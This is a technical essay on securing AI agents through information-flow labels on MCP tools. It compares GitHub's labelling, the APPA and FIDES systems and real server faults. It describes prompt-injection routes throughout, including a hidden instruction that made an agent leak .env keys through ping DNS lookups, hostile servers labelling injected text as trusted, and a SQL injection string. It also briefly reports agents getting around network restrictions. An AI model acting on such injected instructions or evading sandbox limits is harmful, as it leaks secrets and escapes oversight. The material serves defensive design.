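A developer who followed Microsoft's summary would mislabel many of these results, because public repositories contain data that the public cannot see, including draft releases, unpublished vulnerability reports, and alerts that quote a leaked password in full. GitHub added functions to label files and issue lists in version 1.0.5 of the package, but didn't add the ones for this non-public data until version 1.3.0. Between those versions, results with non-public data presumably had no label, and a client that treated unlabeled results as public would have treated a leaked password as fit to publish.

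In repository search, a plausible argument produced a wrong label. On 12 May 2026, gokhanarkan added code that labelled all search results as public, even when some of the matching repositories were private. The stated reason was that the person searching can already open every repository in the results, which is true, but the label must specify who else may read them. The name of a private repository can reveal an unannounced product, and an agent that posted the name in a public comment would disclose it to everyone. The later documentation makes the result private if any matching repository is private.

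The rule for files also depends on where the agent gets them. If someone has committed `.env` to a public repository, anyone can already read it, so "public" is the correct label. But developers normally keep such files only on their own machines. A local `read_file` tool that copied GitHub's rule would label a private `.env` as public because the project around it is public.

GitHub's two systems also differ on integrity. The gateway in GitHub Agentic Workflows uses five levels, which GitHub Next lists from highest to lowest as merged, approved, unapproved, none and blocked. Content on a project's default branch counts as merged, and everything in a private repository counts as at least approved.

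| Data | GitHub's MCP server | GitHub Agentic Workflows |
|---|---|---|
| A file on the default branch of a public repository | untrusted | merged, the highest level |
| An issue in a private repository | untrusted | approved, the second-highest level |

Both answers are defensible. The MCP server labels the public file untrusted because an outsider could have written it, while Agentic Workflows gives it a high level because a maintainer accepted it. If the maintainer overlooked a hidden instruction during review, that instruction is untrusted under the first rule and fully trusted under the second. No formula can translate one scale into the other, so developers who connect the two systems would have to decide whether trust depends on who could have written the content or on who accepted it.

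### How outsiders' text reaches a private repository

GitHub trusts files in private repositories because only collaborators can add them, but collaborators often add text that other people wrote. They copy third-party code into a project, commit samples of customer data for testing, and paste complaints into planning documents.

Suppose a support employee saves a customer's email as `docs/complaint-17.md` in a private repository that the triage agent reads. GitHub's rule labels the file (trusted, private). An attacker with no access to the repository could put an instruction to change the source code in that email. The main model would read the instruction in a trusted context, and the integrity check on `write_file` would pass.

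GitHub's documentation is evidence that outside text is common in private repositories. According to the entries on pkg.go.dev, workflow logs include whatever a run prints, including text from downloaded packages, and security alerts contain descriptions written by outsiders. The package therefore labels both as untrusted in every repository. These labels reflect the developers' judgements about where hostile text could come from, and they don't show whether or how often attackers have used these routes.

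A tool result can also get the wrong label when a trusted bot quotes someone else's text. GitHub Agentic Workflows has a built-in list of trusted bots and treats their content as approved. The list includes Dependabot, which proposes updates to the packages a project uses. Its proposals often quote release notes written by the packages' maintainers, so text that counts as approved may come from a stranger.

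GitHub Next acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the system will label the attacker's comments as approved. An account name is often the best evidence a runtime has of a text's origin, but it shows only which account posted the text, not who was using it.

### Unknown labels in APPA

APPA, the system by Kravchenko and colleagues, marks the result of an unannotated tool as "unknown" and records where it came from. "Unknown" means that the runtime has not yet determined the label, not that the result is at a level between trusted and untrusted.

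The paper orders labels in the opposite direction to FIDES, but the mechanism is easy to state in the notation used above. The agent's context has a pair (*L*, *U*), where *L* is the join of all the labels known so far and *U* is the set of sources whose labels are unknown. Two pieces of data combine as follows:

(*L₁*, *U₁*) combined with (*L₂*, *U₂*) = (*L₁* ⊔ *L₂*, *U₁* ∪ *U₂*)

The agent can continue to work with the data. When it reaches a sink whose policy needs the missing label, APPA runs a registered procedure called a cast, which examines the source and returns a label λ. The deployer sets a ceiling for each cast, which is the most permissive label it may return. APPA accepts λ only if

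ceiling ⊑ λ

and then replaces *L* with *L* ⊔ λ. If there is no suitable cast, or the cast fails, APPA refuses the call. An unannotated `read_file` would therefore fail closed at `post_comment`, whereas Agent Framework's default would let the secret through.

Kravchenko and colleagues prove a two-part result they call no-laundering. The first part is that casts can never make the known label *L* more permissive, and that the final label is at least as restrictive as the join of *L* and the ceilings of all the casts used. This follows directly from how APPA combines labels.

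The second part is that any call APPA allows would also have passed if someone had correctly labelled every tool in advance. For this, the proof assumes that each cast is sound:

correct label of the source ⊑ λ

The cast must never return a label that is too permissive. The proof assumes this, and it is the hardest thing to get right in practice.

Suppose the cast for `read_file` checks the path against a list of public files, and someone has put `.env` on the list by mistake. The cast returns "public" for `.env`, and its ceiling does not stop the error, because the ceiling must also be public for the cast to label the README public. A private ceiling would protect the secret, but it would also prevent the agent from quoting public source code. A ceiling is more useful for integrity, because a deployer can let a cast decide who may read a file and still forbid the cast from labelling the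 contents as trusted.

Casts are part of APPA's trusted computing base, and they may be classifiers that make mistakes. They are still better than a silent default, because the deployer can find and test every such decision. They don't help when a tool's author supplies a wrong label, because APPA accepts that label as given.

### What APPA's benchmark measured

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA in 6,600 runs, of which 3,600 used AgentThreatBench, a public suite of 24 tasks, and 3,000 used the office workflows in Bench-Corp. They ran every task five times with each of three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash) and each of two prompts. One prompt was ordinary, and the other encouraged the agent to take shortcuts and follow instructions it found in data. Programs checked which emails the agent had sent and which files it had changed, so no language model judged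 the outcome.

They left out AgentDojo because current models resist its attacks without a defence. GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of the injected instructions in 160 undefended episodes, so even a defence that did nothing would have scored perfectly.

With its policies switched on, APPA allowed no successful attacks in 1,320 episodes: 720 on AgentThreatBench and 600 on Bench-Corp. The table below averages the Bench-Corp results over the models and prompts, with 600 episodes in each row:

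| Configuration | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| APPA | 89.2% | 0% |
| APPA with permissive policies | 91.0% | 32.8% |
| FIDES labels and checks | 40.5% | 31.7% |
| FIDES with hiding and a quarantined model | 41.0% | 31.2% |
| FIDES with permissive policies | 90.8% | 33.2% |

The FIDES policies that Kravchenko and colleagues wrote blocked more than half of the legitimate work but hardly any of the attacks. Faulty enforcement is unlikely to be the cause, because the checks did block calls. The policies were too strict in some places and missing in others. For instance, one Bench-Corp task allows the agent to send only one copy of a release email, but the FIDES policies had no rule about how often the agent may send something.

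In a separate test of recipients, the FIDES configurations stopped all 30 deliveries to unauthorised people but also all 30 to authorised people, because the policies did not connect each record to the people allowed to receive it. APPA stopped the same 30 unauthorised deliveries and completed 24 of the authorised ones.

The 103 successful memory attacks mentioned earlier, from AgentThreatBench and the FIDES configuration without hiding, suggest the same cause. The appendix lists 30, 36 and 37 successful attacks of all kinds for the three models in this setting, which also total 103, so every successful attack used the one path that the policy did not check. These gaps are in the policies and don't reveal a flaw in FIDES itself.

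APPA's perfect score may also be weaker evidence than 1,320 episodes would normally provide, because they repeat only 44 task designs. If the episodes were independent, zero successful attacks would put the true attack success rate below about 0.23% with 95% confidence. But if all the runs of one design tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to 44 independent trials, and the upper limit rises to about 6.6%. Kravchenko and colleagues also designed Bench-Corp alongside APPA, to exercise APPA's features.

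APPA relies on accurate declarations about its tools, but the experiment did not test what happens when they are wrong. A useful extension would delete or loosen one label at a time and count the attacks that get through.

### Can software infer the labels?

People forget labels and get them wrong, so several projects derive them from existing information. Microsoft suggests using the hints that MCP tools can declare about themselves. The client would assume that anything in a tool's arguments may appear in its result. It would mark results as untrusted if the tool deals with outside sources, and as private if the tool requires a login.

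This takes little effort, but it labels some results too strictly and others too loosely. If GitHub's server requires a login for every call, the rule labels even public issues as private, and the triage agent can't reply to any of them. The customer database is an internal system, so the rule would treat its results as trusted, including the attacker's note. Both mistakes can happen even when every hint is accurate.

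GitHub's guards use better evidence, because they check who wrote each item and whether a maintainer has accepted it. GitHub (2025) introduced a related feature for public repositories, called lockdown mode, in its MCP server. It removes comments by people without permission to change the repository, and returns an error if the agent tries to read an issue that such a person opened. These rules are easy to inspect, and GitHub can reliably look up an author's permissions. However, they still depend on trusted people posting only trustworthy text.

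A third method tries to loosen labels that propagation has made too strict. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar et al., 2024) estimates which inputs influenced a model's output and drops the labels of the rest. If the triage agent had opened a private file but its reply depended only on a public one, the reply could be labeled public. The paper tests two ways of estimating influence and compares them with asking the model which label its output should have. In tests with an agent, the paper's method gave a more permissive label than this baseline in over 85% of cases.

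That figure measures how often the method loosened a label, not how often it was right to do so. For security, the important number is the share of outputs that depended on a secret but lost the secret's label. A secret can also affect an output in ways that are hard to detect, for example by changing one word. A runtime could remove the doubt by having the model write the reply again without the private file and posting only the new version. The file's text could not then appear in the reply, although the decision to leave the file out might depend on the file's contents.

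Developers can also use software to check labels that people have assigned. They could plant a unique marker in every private source, call each tool, and look for results that contain a marker but have a public label. This would find a mislabelled `.env` without running a model or staging an attack. It only works for sources the developers know are private, and it cannot find the error in the customer's note, because that label is wrong about who wrote the text.

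Checking a random sample by hand covers both kinds of mistake but takes more effort. If 1% of results have a wrong label, an auditor must check 299 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95

A rare error needs a much larger sample, and a single mislabelled password file may be very rare indeed among an agent's results.

### Why labels that are too strict also cause harm

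A developer who is unsure of a label can choose the stricter one, and no single choice of this kind can leak anything. But labels that are too strict can stop the agent from working. People then tend to relax a setting for everything, which can allow leaks, because that is usually quicker than finding the label that was too strict.

Triage agents face this pressure more than most because they have to read what strangers write. With lockdown mode on, the agent cannot open most of the issues it is supposed to sort. A strict integrity minimum in Agentic Workflows has the same effect, and GitHub's reference page suggests setting the minimum to "none" for triage bots, with appropriate safeguards. This setting admits everything except content from blocked users. That is reasonable while the agent can only sort issues, but it becomes dangerous if somebody later gives the agent a tool like `write_file`.

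Narrower exceptions are safer. In GitHub's system, a maintainer can raise a single issue to "approved" by adding one of the ordinary tags that projects use to organise issues. The maintainer should read the issue first, and the approval should cover only the text they read. People can edit their own issues, so an attacker could submit a harmless report, wait for approval and then insert the instructions. Unless the system withdraws the approval after an edit, the new text will inherit it.

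The recommended procedures for adjusting labels also tend to loosen them. Microsoft recommends that developers first run Agent Framework without enforcement, check which calls it would have blocked, and turn enforcement on once there are few enough false alarms. GitHub Next suggests reviewing the log of filtered content and adjusting the minimum. Both procedures reveal only labels that are too strict, so a developer who repeats them until the alarms stop may have stopped some of them by making labels too loose.

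Developers can correct for this by reviewing allowed calls as well. For the triage agent, they could sample the comments it has posted, list the data that was in the context each time, and check whether every label was right. They should also record a reason for each relaxed label, so that a developer who later adds a sink or data source can tell whether the reason still holds.

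## What must a tool's own code do for its labels to be true?

A developer can choose a sensible label for a tool's results and still be wrong about what the tool does. The runtime sends a call and gets back a result, but it cannot detect which files the code opened in between, which servers it contacted, or whether it completed the task. A "public" label on the result is true only if the code read nothing private while producing it.

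Kravchenko and colleagues write such expectations down as a tool contract, which in APPA has three parts: the label the result will add to the context, the effects of a successful call on the outside world, and the conditions for running the call. For `post_comment`, the result might add no restriction, the effect would be a published comment, and the condition would be that the context is public. APPA enforces the conditions, but its designers assume that the tool's code matches the rest of the contract.

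### How honest tools break their contracts

Suppose `read_issue` caches recent issues to save calls to GitHub, and keys them by issue number alone. A colleague's agent fetches issue 42 of a private project, and just afterward the triage agent asks for issue 42 of the public one. The tool returns the private issue with the label public, because the call named a public repository. The cache belongs in R(f), the set of things the tool may read, but the tool's author may never have thought of it as a data source.

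A client has no reason to know about storage of this kind while everything works. Asana (2025), which makes project-management software, reported that its MCP server failed for about 100 users over three hours during a Cloudflare outage, because the server relied on a Cloudflare storage service.

A tool that only reads data can still send requests. If `read_issue` fetches a preview of every link in an issue, a stranger could add a link to an address that only the tool's own machine can reach. This attack is called server-side request forgery. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, mentions the address where a cloud machine can get its own credentials. A preview of that address would put the credentials in the result, and the tool would label them (untrusted, public) like the rest of the issue. *MCP-38* cites an industry estimate that up to 30% of tested servers are vulnerable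 to this attack.

Other tools are harmless with most arguments and dangerous with a few. The command `ping` tests whether another computer responds, and Claude Code once ran it without asking for approval. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack that used this exemption. An instruction hidden in a code file told the agent to read keys from `.env` and put them in the name of the computer to ping. `ping` looks up the name in DNS, the internet's directory, before contacting the computer, and that lookup carried the keys to the attacker's server. A runtime with labels could stop this if the developer declared `ping` a sink with a public cap, but a developer who thought of it as a read-only diagnostic would leave the cap out.

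The code may also mistake data for commands. Suppose `get_customer` looks up a company whose name the agent copied from an issue:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE company = '" + company + "'"
```

If the stranger gives the company name as `x' OR 'a'='a`, the query's condition is true for every row, and the tool returns the whole customer table. The label "private" is still correct if there are only two confidentiality levels, but a reader set is wrong, because it names the people who may see one customer's record and the result contains every customer's. The usual fix is to pass the name to the database separately from the query.

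According to *MCPGuard* (2025), tool servers are prone to this mistake because they often pass model-generated arguments straight to the underlying program. When that program is a command shell, the attacker can use those arguments to run any command that the tool's account permits.

Finally, a tool may call a language model. In FIDES, the quarantined model is a tool named `query_llm`. Its label is right because the model receives only the question and the chosen variables, and has no tools of its own. A `summarise_issue` tool from another developer might keep a history of earlier requests, and its summary of a public issue could then include a phrase from a private one. Its model might also search the web, which would add an undeclared read and an undeclared effect.

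A tool's code must also enforce the output format if a policy endorses yes-or-no answers. Costa and colleagues use constrained decoding, which restricts the model's choices as it writes so that the output always fits the format. A tool that only prompts its model to reply "yes" or "no" could return a paragraph of the attacker's instructions.

### Reading and sending in one call

Even an accurate contract does not help if the runtime uses it too late. The tool `share_legal_packet`, which reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one call, comes from a Bench-Corp task in which the user asks an agent to share a legal packet with outside counsel. For the proof that accompanies this example, Kravchenko and colleagues use two possible readers, internal and external:

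| | Readers |
|---|---|
| Context label before the call | {internal, external} |
| Label that the tool's result adds, according to its contract | {internal} |
| Recipient of the email | {external} |

A runtime that checks only the label before the call asks whether the recipient is among the permitted readers of the context:

{external} ⊆ {internal, external}

This is true, so the runtime allows the call. It narrows the context label to {internal} only when the result comes back, after the packet has left.

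APPA first works out the label that the call would produce:

{internal, external} ∩ {internal} = {internal}

The recipient is not in this set, so APPA refuses the call before the tool opens the ledger. Outside counsel may well be entitled to the packet, in which case a registered authority can approve the call.

A call can fail the check without leaking anything, because APPA treats everything the tool returns as though it could have gone into the message. Suppose `post_comment` published a comment and then returned a private note from the moderators. The call would fail the check even if the comment contained only public text.

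Splitting the tool avoids the problem. If the agent calls `read_ledger` and then `send_email`, the ledger enters the context before the email leaves, so an ordinary check on the current label is enough. The developer would also have to remove the combined tool, or the agent could still use it.

### The second check, and what neither check can detect

Services sometimes return something other than what their contracts specify, so APPA also checks the result before it enters the context. Suppose `share_legal_packet` should return only the word "sent", but a new version also returns the text of the packet, labelled {internal}. The second check finds the stricter label, and the agent cannot pass the text on as public. The check cannot stop the email, because the tool has already sent it.

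Suppose the developer forgot the ledger when writing the contract and declared that the result adds no restriction. The first check computes a label of {internal, external} and allows the call. The tool emails the packet and returns "sent", which matches the contract, so the second check also passes.

| Result label in the contract | What the tool returns | First check | Second check | Consequence |
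|---|---|---|---|---|
| {internal} | Nothing, because it never runs | Refuses | Not reached | No leak |
| {internal, external} | "sent" | Allows | Allows | The packet leaks, and the context stays public |
| {internal, external} | The packet, labelled {internal} | Allows | Finds the stricter label | The packet leaks, but the agent cannot send it outside again |

Both checks rely on information from the people who wrote or configured the tool. The first uses the contract, and the second uses the returned value and its label. If the author overlooked the ledger in both places, the runtime can't catch the mistake without independent evidence, such as a record of the files the tool opened.

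### When a tool reports the wrong outcome

Some policies depend on what has already happened. APPA keeps a log of effects and supports rules that require an effect to be in the log already and rules that require it to be absent. The second kind can express "exactly once". The Bench-Corp task that permits only one release email needs the second kind, because the user asks for one email to the Customer Success team and a copy to an archive address.

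APPA logs an effect when the tool reports success. A lost reply is enough to break the rule:

1. The log contains no release, so APPA allows the email.
2. The mail server accepts the message and delivers it.
3. The connection drops before the confirmation reaches the tool.
4. The tool reports a failure, and APPA logs no effect.
5. The agent tries again, the check passes, and a second email goes out.

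Every label in this sequence may be correct. With a bank transfer instead of an email, the customer would pay twice.

APPA could count attempts instead of successes, but then an attempt that really failed would still use up the only permitted email. The agent could not restore it, because APPA never deletes effects from the log. Only an authority with permission to waive the one-email limit could let the message through.

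Kravchenko and colleagues suggest idempotency keys or reconciliation. An idempotency key is a unique identifier attached to an action so that the receiving service can recognise a repeated request and ignore it. The runtime should create the key and reuse it for every retry. If the model could choose a new key when it reworded the email, the service would treat the retry as a separate message. Reconciliation means checking with the service whether the first request took effect before retrying it. After a failed `post_comment`, for example, the triage agent's runtime could list the comments on the issue and look for the one it tried to post.

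A false report of success causes the opposite problem. One Bench-Corp policy requires the agent to log a pre-clearance ticket before it emails contract terms to a client. If the ticket tool reports success without saving anything, APPA records the ticket as created and allows the email.

Failed calls can also leave data with the wrong labels. Suppose a tool writes a private summary into a shared file and then crashes. If the runtime updates the labels on stored data only after successful calls, the file keeps its old public label, and the runtime treats the summary as public when another tool reads it.

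### Faults in real tool servers

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) searched public vulnerability records for "MCP" and found 119 entries up to February 2026. Many used the initials for something else, such as a type of chip packaging. Of the 24 that remained after filtering, 11 were in tool servers, eight in clients and five in the software kits that developers use to build both. In 18 of the 24, the software passed input to a sensitive operation without checking it properly. The sample is small and includes only faults that somebody found and published.

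Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested running servers instead. In July 2026 he audited 414 publicly reachable servers and reported 68 vulnerabilities, including SQL injection and requests to the cloud-credentials address. Some servers may have had more than one vulnerability, so the figures do not give the share of faulty servers. Servers that developers run privately on their own machines may also differ.

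Two of the faults that He and colleagues examine were in `mcp-server-git`, Anthropic's official server for Git. In one, the server's optional `--repository` setting was supposed to confine it to a single repository. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) explains that the server did not check whether the path in each later call was inside that repository, so a call could reach any other repository that the server's process could open. The repaired version resolves the configured and requested paths, following any symbolic links, and compares them before it runs Git. He and colleagues rate the fault critical, while INCIBE rates it medium. INCIBE lists the first safe version as 2025.12.17, but GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), updated three days after publication, lists it as 2025.12.18.

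Whether labels would have contained this fault depends on how the runtime computed them. Suppose the triage agent's developer confined the server to the public project and therefore labelled all its results public. An attacker could file an issue that directs the agent to a private repository on the same machine, and `post_comment` would publish what the agent found there. If the label were based on the repository that the server actually opened, it would be private, and the runtime would stop the comment. The developer would need to derive that label separately, because a label based on the `--repository` setting would still be public.

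The other fault, CVE-2025-68144, was that the server passed the arguments of the `git_diff` and `git_checkout` tools to Git without checking whether they were really options. `git_diff` compares two versions of a project, so a developer would naturally declare it read-only, but Git's `--output` option makes it write the comparison to a file. He and colleagues also show an argument intended to run a shell command that sends a system file to the attacker.

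The damage happens before `git_diff` returns anything, so a correct label on its result would not have prevented it, but the label on its argument might have. If the attacker's text supplied the argument or influenced the model that wrote it, the argument is untrusted, and a policy that required trusted arguments would block the call. In Agent Framework, though, a developer would probably put a read-only tool on the list of tools allowed to run in an untrusted context.

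Labels would have helped least in Asana's case. The company introduced its MCP server in early May 2025 and discovered on 4 June that a bug could show one customer's data to users at other organisations. The server was offline from 5 to 17 June, according to SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025). Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) lists task details, comments and uploaded files among the data at risk, and reports Asana's estimate that the bug affected about 1,000 customers. UpGuard (2025) also notes that it was not an outside attack.

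The disclosure would still have happened if every customer's agent had run a perfect label checker. Asana's server sent the data to the wrong customer before that customer's runtime could check anything, and the owner's runtime was not involved in the call. A correct label could at most have stopped the recipient's agent from spreading the data further. Only a check inside Asana's server, between the stored data and the reply, could have prevented the disclosure.

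Labels are better suited to two faults listed in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026). In `ios-simulator-mcp`, text from a model misled by an attacker could reach a command shell. In the MCP server for Kong Konnect, a platform for managing APIs, planted instructions could cause requests that the user never intended. If the runtime treats the affected tools as sinks that require a trusted context, it refuses these calls even though the servers are still faulty.

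### Checking the tool from outside

Kolluri and colleagues trust the tools' code, whereas *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* generally places tools and their outputs outside the trusted computing base. However, the paper does trust the labels and any part of a tool that enforcement needs, which narrows the difference. A `read_file` that labels its own results falls under this exception. Developers can remove such a tool from the trusted computing base only if something else limits or checks what it does.

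Narrow credentials limit what a tool can reach. If the account behind `read_issue` can open only the public project, a bug in the tool's code cannot make it fetch a private issue through that account. GitHub enforces the limit, so a "public" label no longer depends on the tool choosing the right repository. This works only if each tool has its own account. When all the tools on a server share the developer's full access, any of them can return anything the developer can read. Narrow credentials do little for integrity, since strangers can write in the public project.

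An output schema is a fixed format for results. APPA's validator accepts values such as true or false, numbers within set limits, and choices from a closed list, and it rejects free text. In one of the paper's examples, a separate copy of the agent reads an untrusted web page and may return only a ticket number, a severity and a component name. An attacker's instructions do not fit into these fields, but a false severity does, because the schema limits only the form of the answer.

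A small format can also carry secrets. Suppose there are four severities, 16 components and a million possible ticket numbers. One answer can then carry

log₂(4 × 16 × 1,000,000) ≈ 26 bits

A random eight-character password made of letters and digits has about 48 bits, so two answers can carry it. Developers can reduce the harm from false answers by removing dangerous choices. In APPA's email-sorting tests, the policy accepted only "normal" and "spam" as categories, so an attacker could not get an email marked "important".

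Network limits control where a tool can send data. If `read_issue` runs in its own container and can contact only GitHub, it cannot fetch a preview from the attacker's server or the cloud-credentials address. The limits have to cover DNS lookups, or the `ping` attack still works. They also have to cover any shared service that can make requests for the tool. In internal evaluations at OpenAI, agents used a shared package service to get around network restrictions. Starting a fresh container for each call would clear any cache kept inside the container, but it would delay every call.

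The most direct remedy is to observe what the tool actually reads and writes. The operating system can record each file a process opens and each connection it attempts. A runtime could then compute the label from those files instead of the developer's list. It could also hold every outgoing connection until it had checked the current label. When `share_legal_packet` opened the ledger, its process would become readable by {internal} only, and the runtime would refuse the connection to outside counsel even if the contract didn't list the ledger.

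This assumes the ledger is a local file with a correct label. It is also imprecise, because everything the process sends after opening a private file counts as private. A server that handled many calls in one process would soon be unable to send public data, so each call would need a new process.

The remedies stop different faults:

| Fault | Narrow credentials | Output schema | Network limits | Observed reads and writes |
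|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cache returns a private issue | No, if another account filled the cache | No, because an issue is free text | No | Yes, if the cache keeps separately labelled files |
| A link preview fetches cloud credentials | No | Only if the schema has no room for them | Yes | Yes, if the runtime holds the request |
| `ping` sends a secret in a name | No | No | Yes, if they cover DNS | Yes, if the runtime holds the lookup |
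| SQL injection returns every customer | Only if the account cannot read the other rows | It can limit the result to one record | No | No, because the operating system does not see individual rows |
| A summarising model remembers a private issue | No, if the text is already in its history | It limits how much can come back | No | Only if the history is in labelled files |

No column covers every row, and the last column depends on access to the machine that runs the tool. If the tool runs on another company's server, the developer can observe the connection to that server but not the tool's reads and writes there.

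## What changes when a third party runs the tool server?

When another company runs a tool's server, the developer can't inspect the server's code, run it in a container, or stop the company from replacing it. The client, the part of the agent runtime that exchanges messages with the server, has no other information about it. Some of those messages also determine how the runtime's own checks behave.

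Suppose the triage agent's maintainers receive many issues in languages they don't read, so they add `translate`, a tool that an outside company offers through MCP. It takes a text and returns an English version.

### Discovery, calls and hints

The client first sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with a definition of each tool, which contains a name, a description for the model, a schema for the arguments, and optional annotations. When the model calls a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, and the server returns a result.

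The annotations include four hints about how a tool behaves:

| Hint | What "true" means | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not change its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | true |
| `idempotentHint` | The client can safely repeat a call with the same arguments | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | true |

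A tool that declares no hints gets worst-case defaults. However, a post on the Model Context Protocol blog reports that many servers ship without hints and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

A server's operator can declare a tool read-only even if it deletes files. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), in the current revision of 28 July, therefore states that "clients MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". Each client decides which servers to trust, and according to the blog post, most clients trust any server that has been installed. The rule has no effect in those clients, because only installed servers can send annotations.

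Microsoft suggests simple policies based on the hints. A client could always allow tools that are read-only and closed-world, allow read-only open-world tools only when all the arguments are public, and ask the user about destructive tools. If the company behind `translate` falsely declares it closed-world, then under the first policy the company can receive any text the agent passes to the tool, including private source code.

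The hint can be true and still mislead the maintainers. The blog post points out that "external" can mean outside a corporate network or outside a single machine, depending on where the server runs. A company that translates everything on its own computers could honestly call its tool closed-world. But the company is external to the maintainers, and each call sends it a copy of the text.

### How Microsoft's prototype carries labels and policies

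MCP has no fields for information-flow labels. Microsoft's prototype puts them in `_meta`, a field for extra information that clients and servers can ignore if they don't recognise its contents. Here is a simplified call to `translate`, made after the agent has opened a private file. The issue's text comes from a hidden variable:

```
tools/call
  name:        translate
  arguments:   text = (the body of the issue)
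  _meta:       com.github.ifc/labels
                 $                   trusted, private
                 $.arguments.text    untrusted, public

result
  content:     (the translation)
  _meta:       com.github.ifc/labels
                 $                   untrusted, private
```

The label on `$` in the call is the context label. A server that understands labels returns the join of the labels it receives and the labels of any other data it uses. In the FIDES loop, the runtime computes this join itself, but here the client has to accept the server's label or compute its own.

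The request also gives the server more information than it needs. If a label lists the people who may read a text, the server receives that list too.

When a client asks for a server's tools, the server can send a policy for each one, again in `_meta`. The policy is either a short program or the name of a well-known policy. Microsoft's prototype uses Rego, an existing policy language, and each policy determines whether a call is allowed, refused or referred to a person.

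Microsoft's example is a policy for a tool that sends messages to a channel in Teams, its workplace chat program:

1. If the model decided on the call in a trusted context, allow it.
2. Otherwise, ask the server for the channel's members, and allow the call if all of them may read the message.
3. Otherwise, ask the user, and list the members who may not read it.

The second step computes

missing = members − permitted readers

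and allows the call if `missing` is empty. Suppose a message contains Priya's sales figures, so only Alex and Priya may read it, but Marco is in the channel too. If the context is untrusted, the decision depends on what the server returns:

| Members that the server returns | Missing | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Alex, Priya, Marco | Marco | Ask the user |
| Alex, Priya | Nobody | Allow |
| An empty list | Nobody | Allow |

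A failed lookup could have the same effect as an empty list. In Rego, collecting items from a value that doesn't exist produces an empty set, so the policy may allow the call unless the software running it treats the failed lookup as an error. A simple improvement would be to refuse the call unless the list includes the sender, who must be a member to post.

The lookup also sends the server the channel's identifier, which the model supplied, before the policy decides whether to allow the message. A misled model could put part of a secret there instead, and the server would receive it even if the policy then refused the message. Microsoft lets policies use only read-only, closed-world tools for lookups, but the server also declares those properties itself.

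### What the client takes from the server

The channel policy is one of several places where a false message from the server can change a security decision:

| What the server supplies | What the client uses it for | What a false or hostile value can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | Sending the call to the right server and finding the tool's settings | Redirect calls meant for another tool |
| Description | Telling the model what the tool does | Give the model instructions before any tool has run |
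| Hints | Choosing a policy | Let private arguments through |
| Policy | Deciding about a call | Allow every call |
| Answers to a policy's questions | Completing the decision | Hide an unauthorised reader |
| Labels on results | Updating the context label | Make an attacker's text count as trusted |

In FIDES, a tool description's label becomes part of the label on every reply from the model. If the developer labels the translation company's description as untrusted, the context is untrusted from the first query, and the agent can never call `write_file`. If the developer labels it as trusted, the company can write instructions that the model reads in a trusted context. The developer can avoid both problems by replacing the description with their own.

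The July revision also contains two less obvious ways for data to leave. A server can answer a call with a request for more information, such as a username, and the client then repeats the call with that information added. The runtime has to check the additions as it checks the original arguments. A server can also mark arguments for the client to copy into its web request headers, where proxies along the way can read them. The specification advises server developers not to do this with passwords or personal data, but a hostile operator may ignore that advice.

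### A server that is malicious from the start

A hostile operator of `translate` can use the false closed-world hint to collect private text. The operator can also return a translation that includes an instruction to change the project's source code, and label the translation trusted. The main model would then read the instruction in a trusted context, and a call to `write_file` would pass its integrity check.

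A remote operator usually gains little from a false confidentiality label, because the operator already has whatever the server returns and could publish it without the agent's help. The label matters more when the server runs on the developer's own machine and might be able to read the password in `.env` but has no network access to send it out. If the server returned the password labelled (trusted, public), with an instruction to post it, the agent would publish it through `post_comment`. So blocking network access doesn't protect a secret from a hostile tool that supplies its own labels.

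The operator can also give a tool the same name as another server's tool. Names are unique only within one server, so the specification recommends that clients add a server identifier to each name. It warns against using the server's name for itself as that identifier, because two servers can choose the same name. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) reports that testers have used such name collisions to redirect calls in unprotected systems. The triage agent exempts `read_issue` from one of its checks by name, so a hostile tool that took over that name might inherit the exemption.

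The best-documented malicious MCP server was not harmful in its first version, although its name was deceptive from the beginning.

### A server that changes after approval

In September 2025 someone published a package called `postmark-mcp` on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. It let agents send emails through Postmark, an email delivery service. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package, which impersonated the company. After 15 versions, the publisher added a backdoor in version 1.0.16 that made the server send a blind copy of every email to an outside address.

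The Hacker News (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, so the fifteen harmless versions covered only about two days. The security company Koi discovered the backdoor after its monitoring software flagged a change in the package's behaviour. OSV's public record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious version, and the publisher deleted the package from npm.

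The backdoor is well established, but the number of victims is uncertain, and the estimate of how many emails it forwarded is much weaker. The Hacker News counted 1,643 downloads in total, which may include downloads by automated systems and by people who never used the package. iTnews' *First malicious MCP server for AI found* reports Koi's estimate that the server forwarded between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day, or about two to nine per download.

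Correct labels wouldn't have prevented this. Suppose an agent sends Priya's figures to Alex. The policy checks the recipient in the call against the permitted readers and correctly allows the call. The server then adds the attacker as a recipient and can still return an ordinary confirmation. Limiting the server's network access to the mail service probably wouldn't have helped either, because the copy went out as part of a legitimate email. A proxy outside the package could have caught the extra recipient by comparing the email's full recipient list with the arguments in the approved call.

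MCP gives clients little warning of such changes. A server's tool list may change at any time. Servers that support change notices "should" send them to subscribed clients but aren't required to. Clients may also cache the list for as long as the server suggests, which is five minutes in the specification's example. A change to a tool's code doesn't trigger a notice if the tool's definition stays the same.

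### A server whose operator or suppliers are compromised

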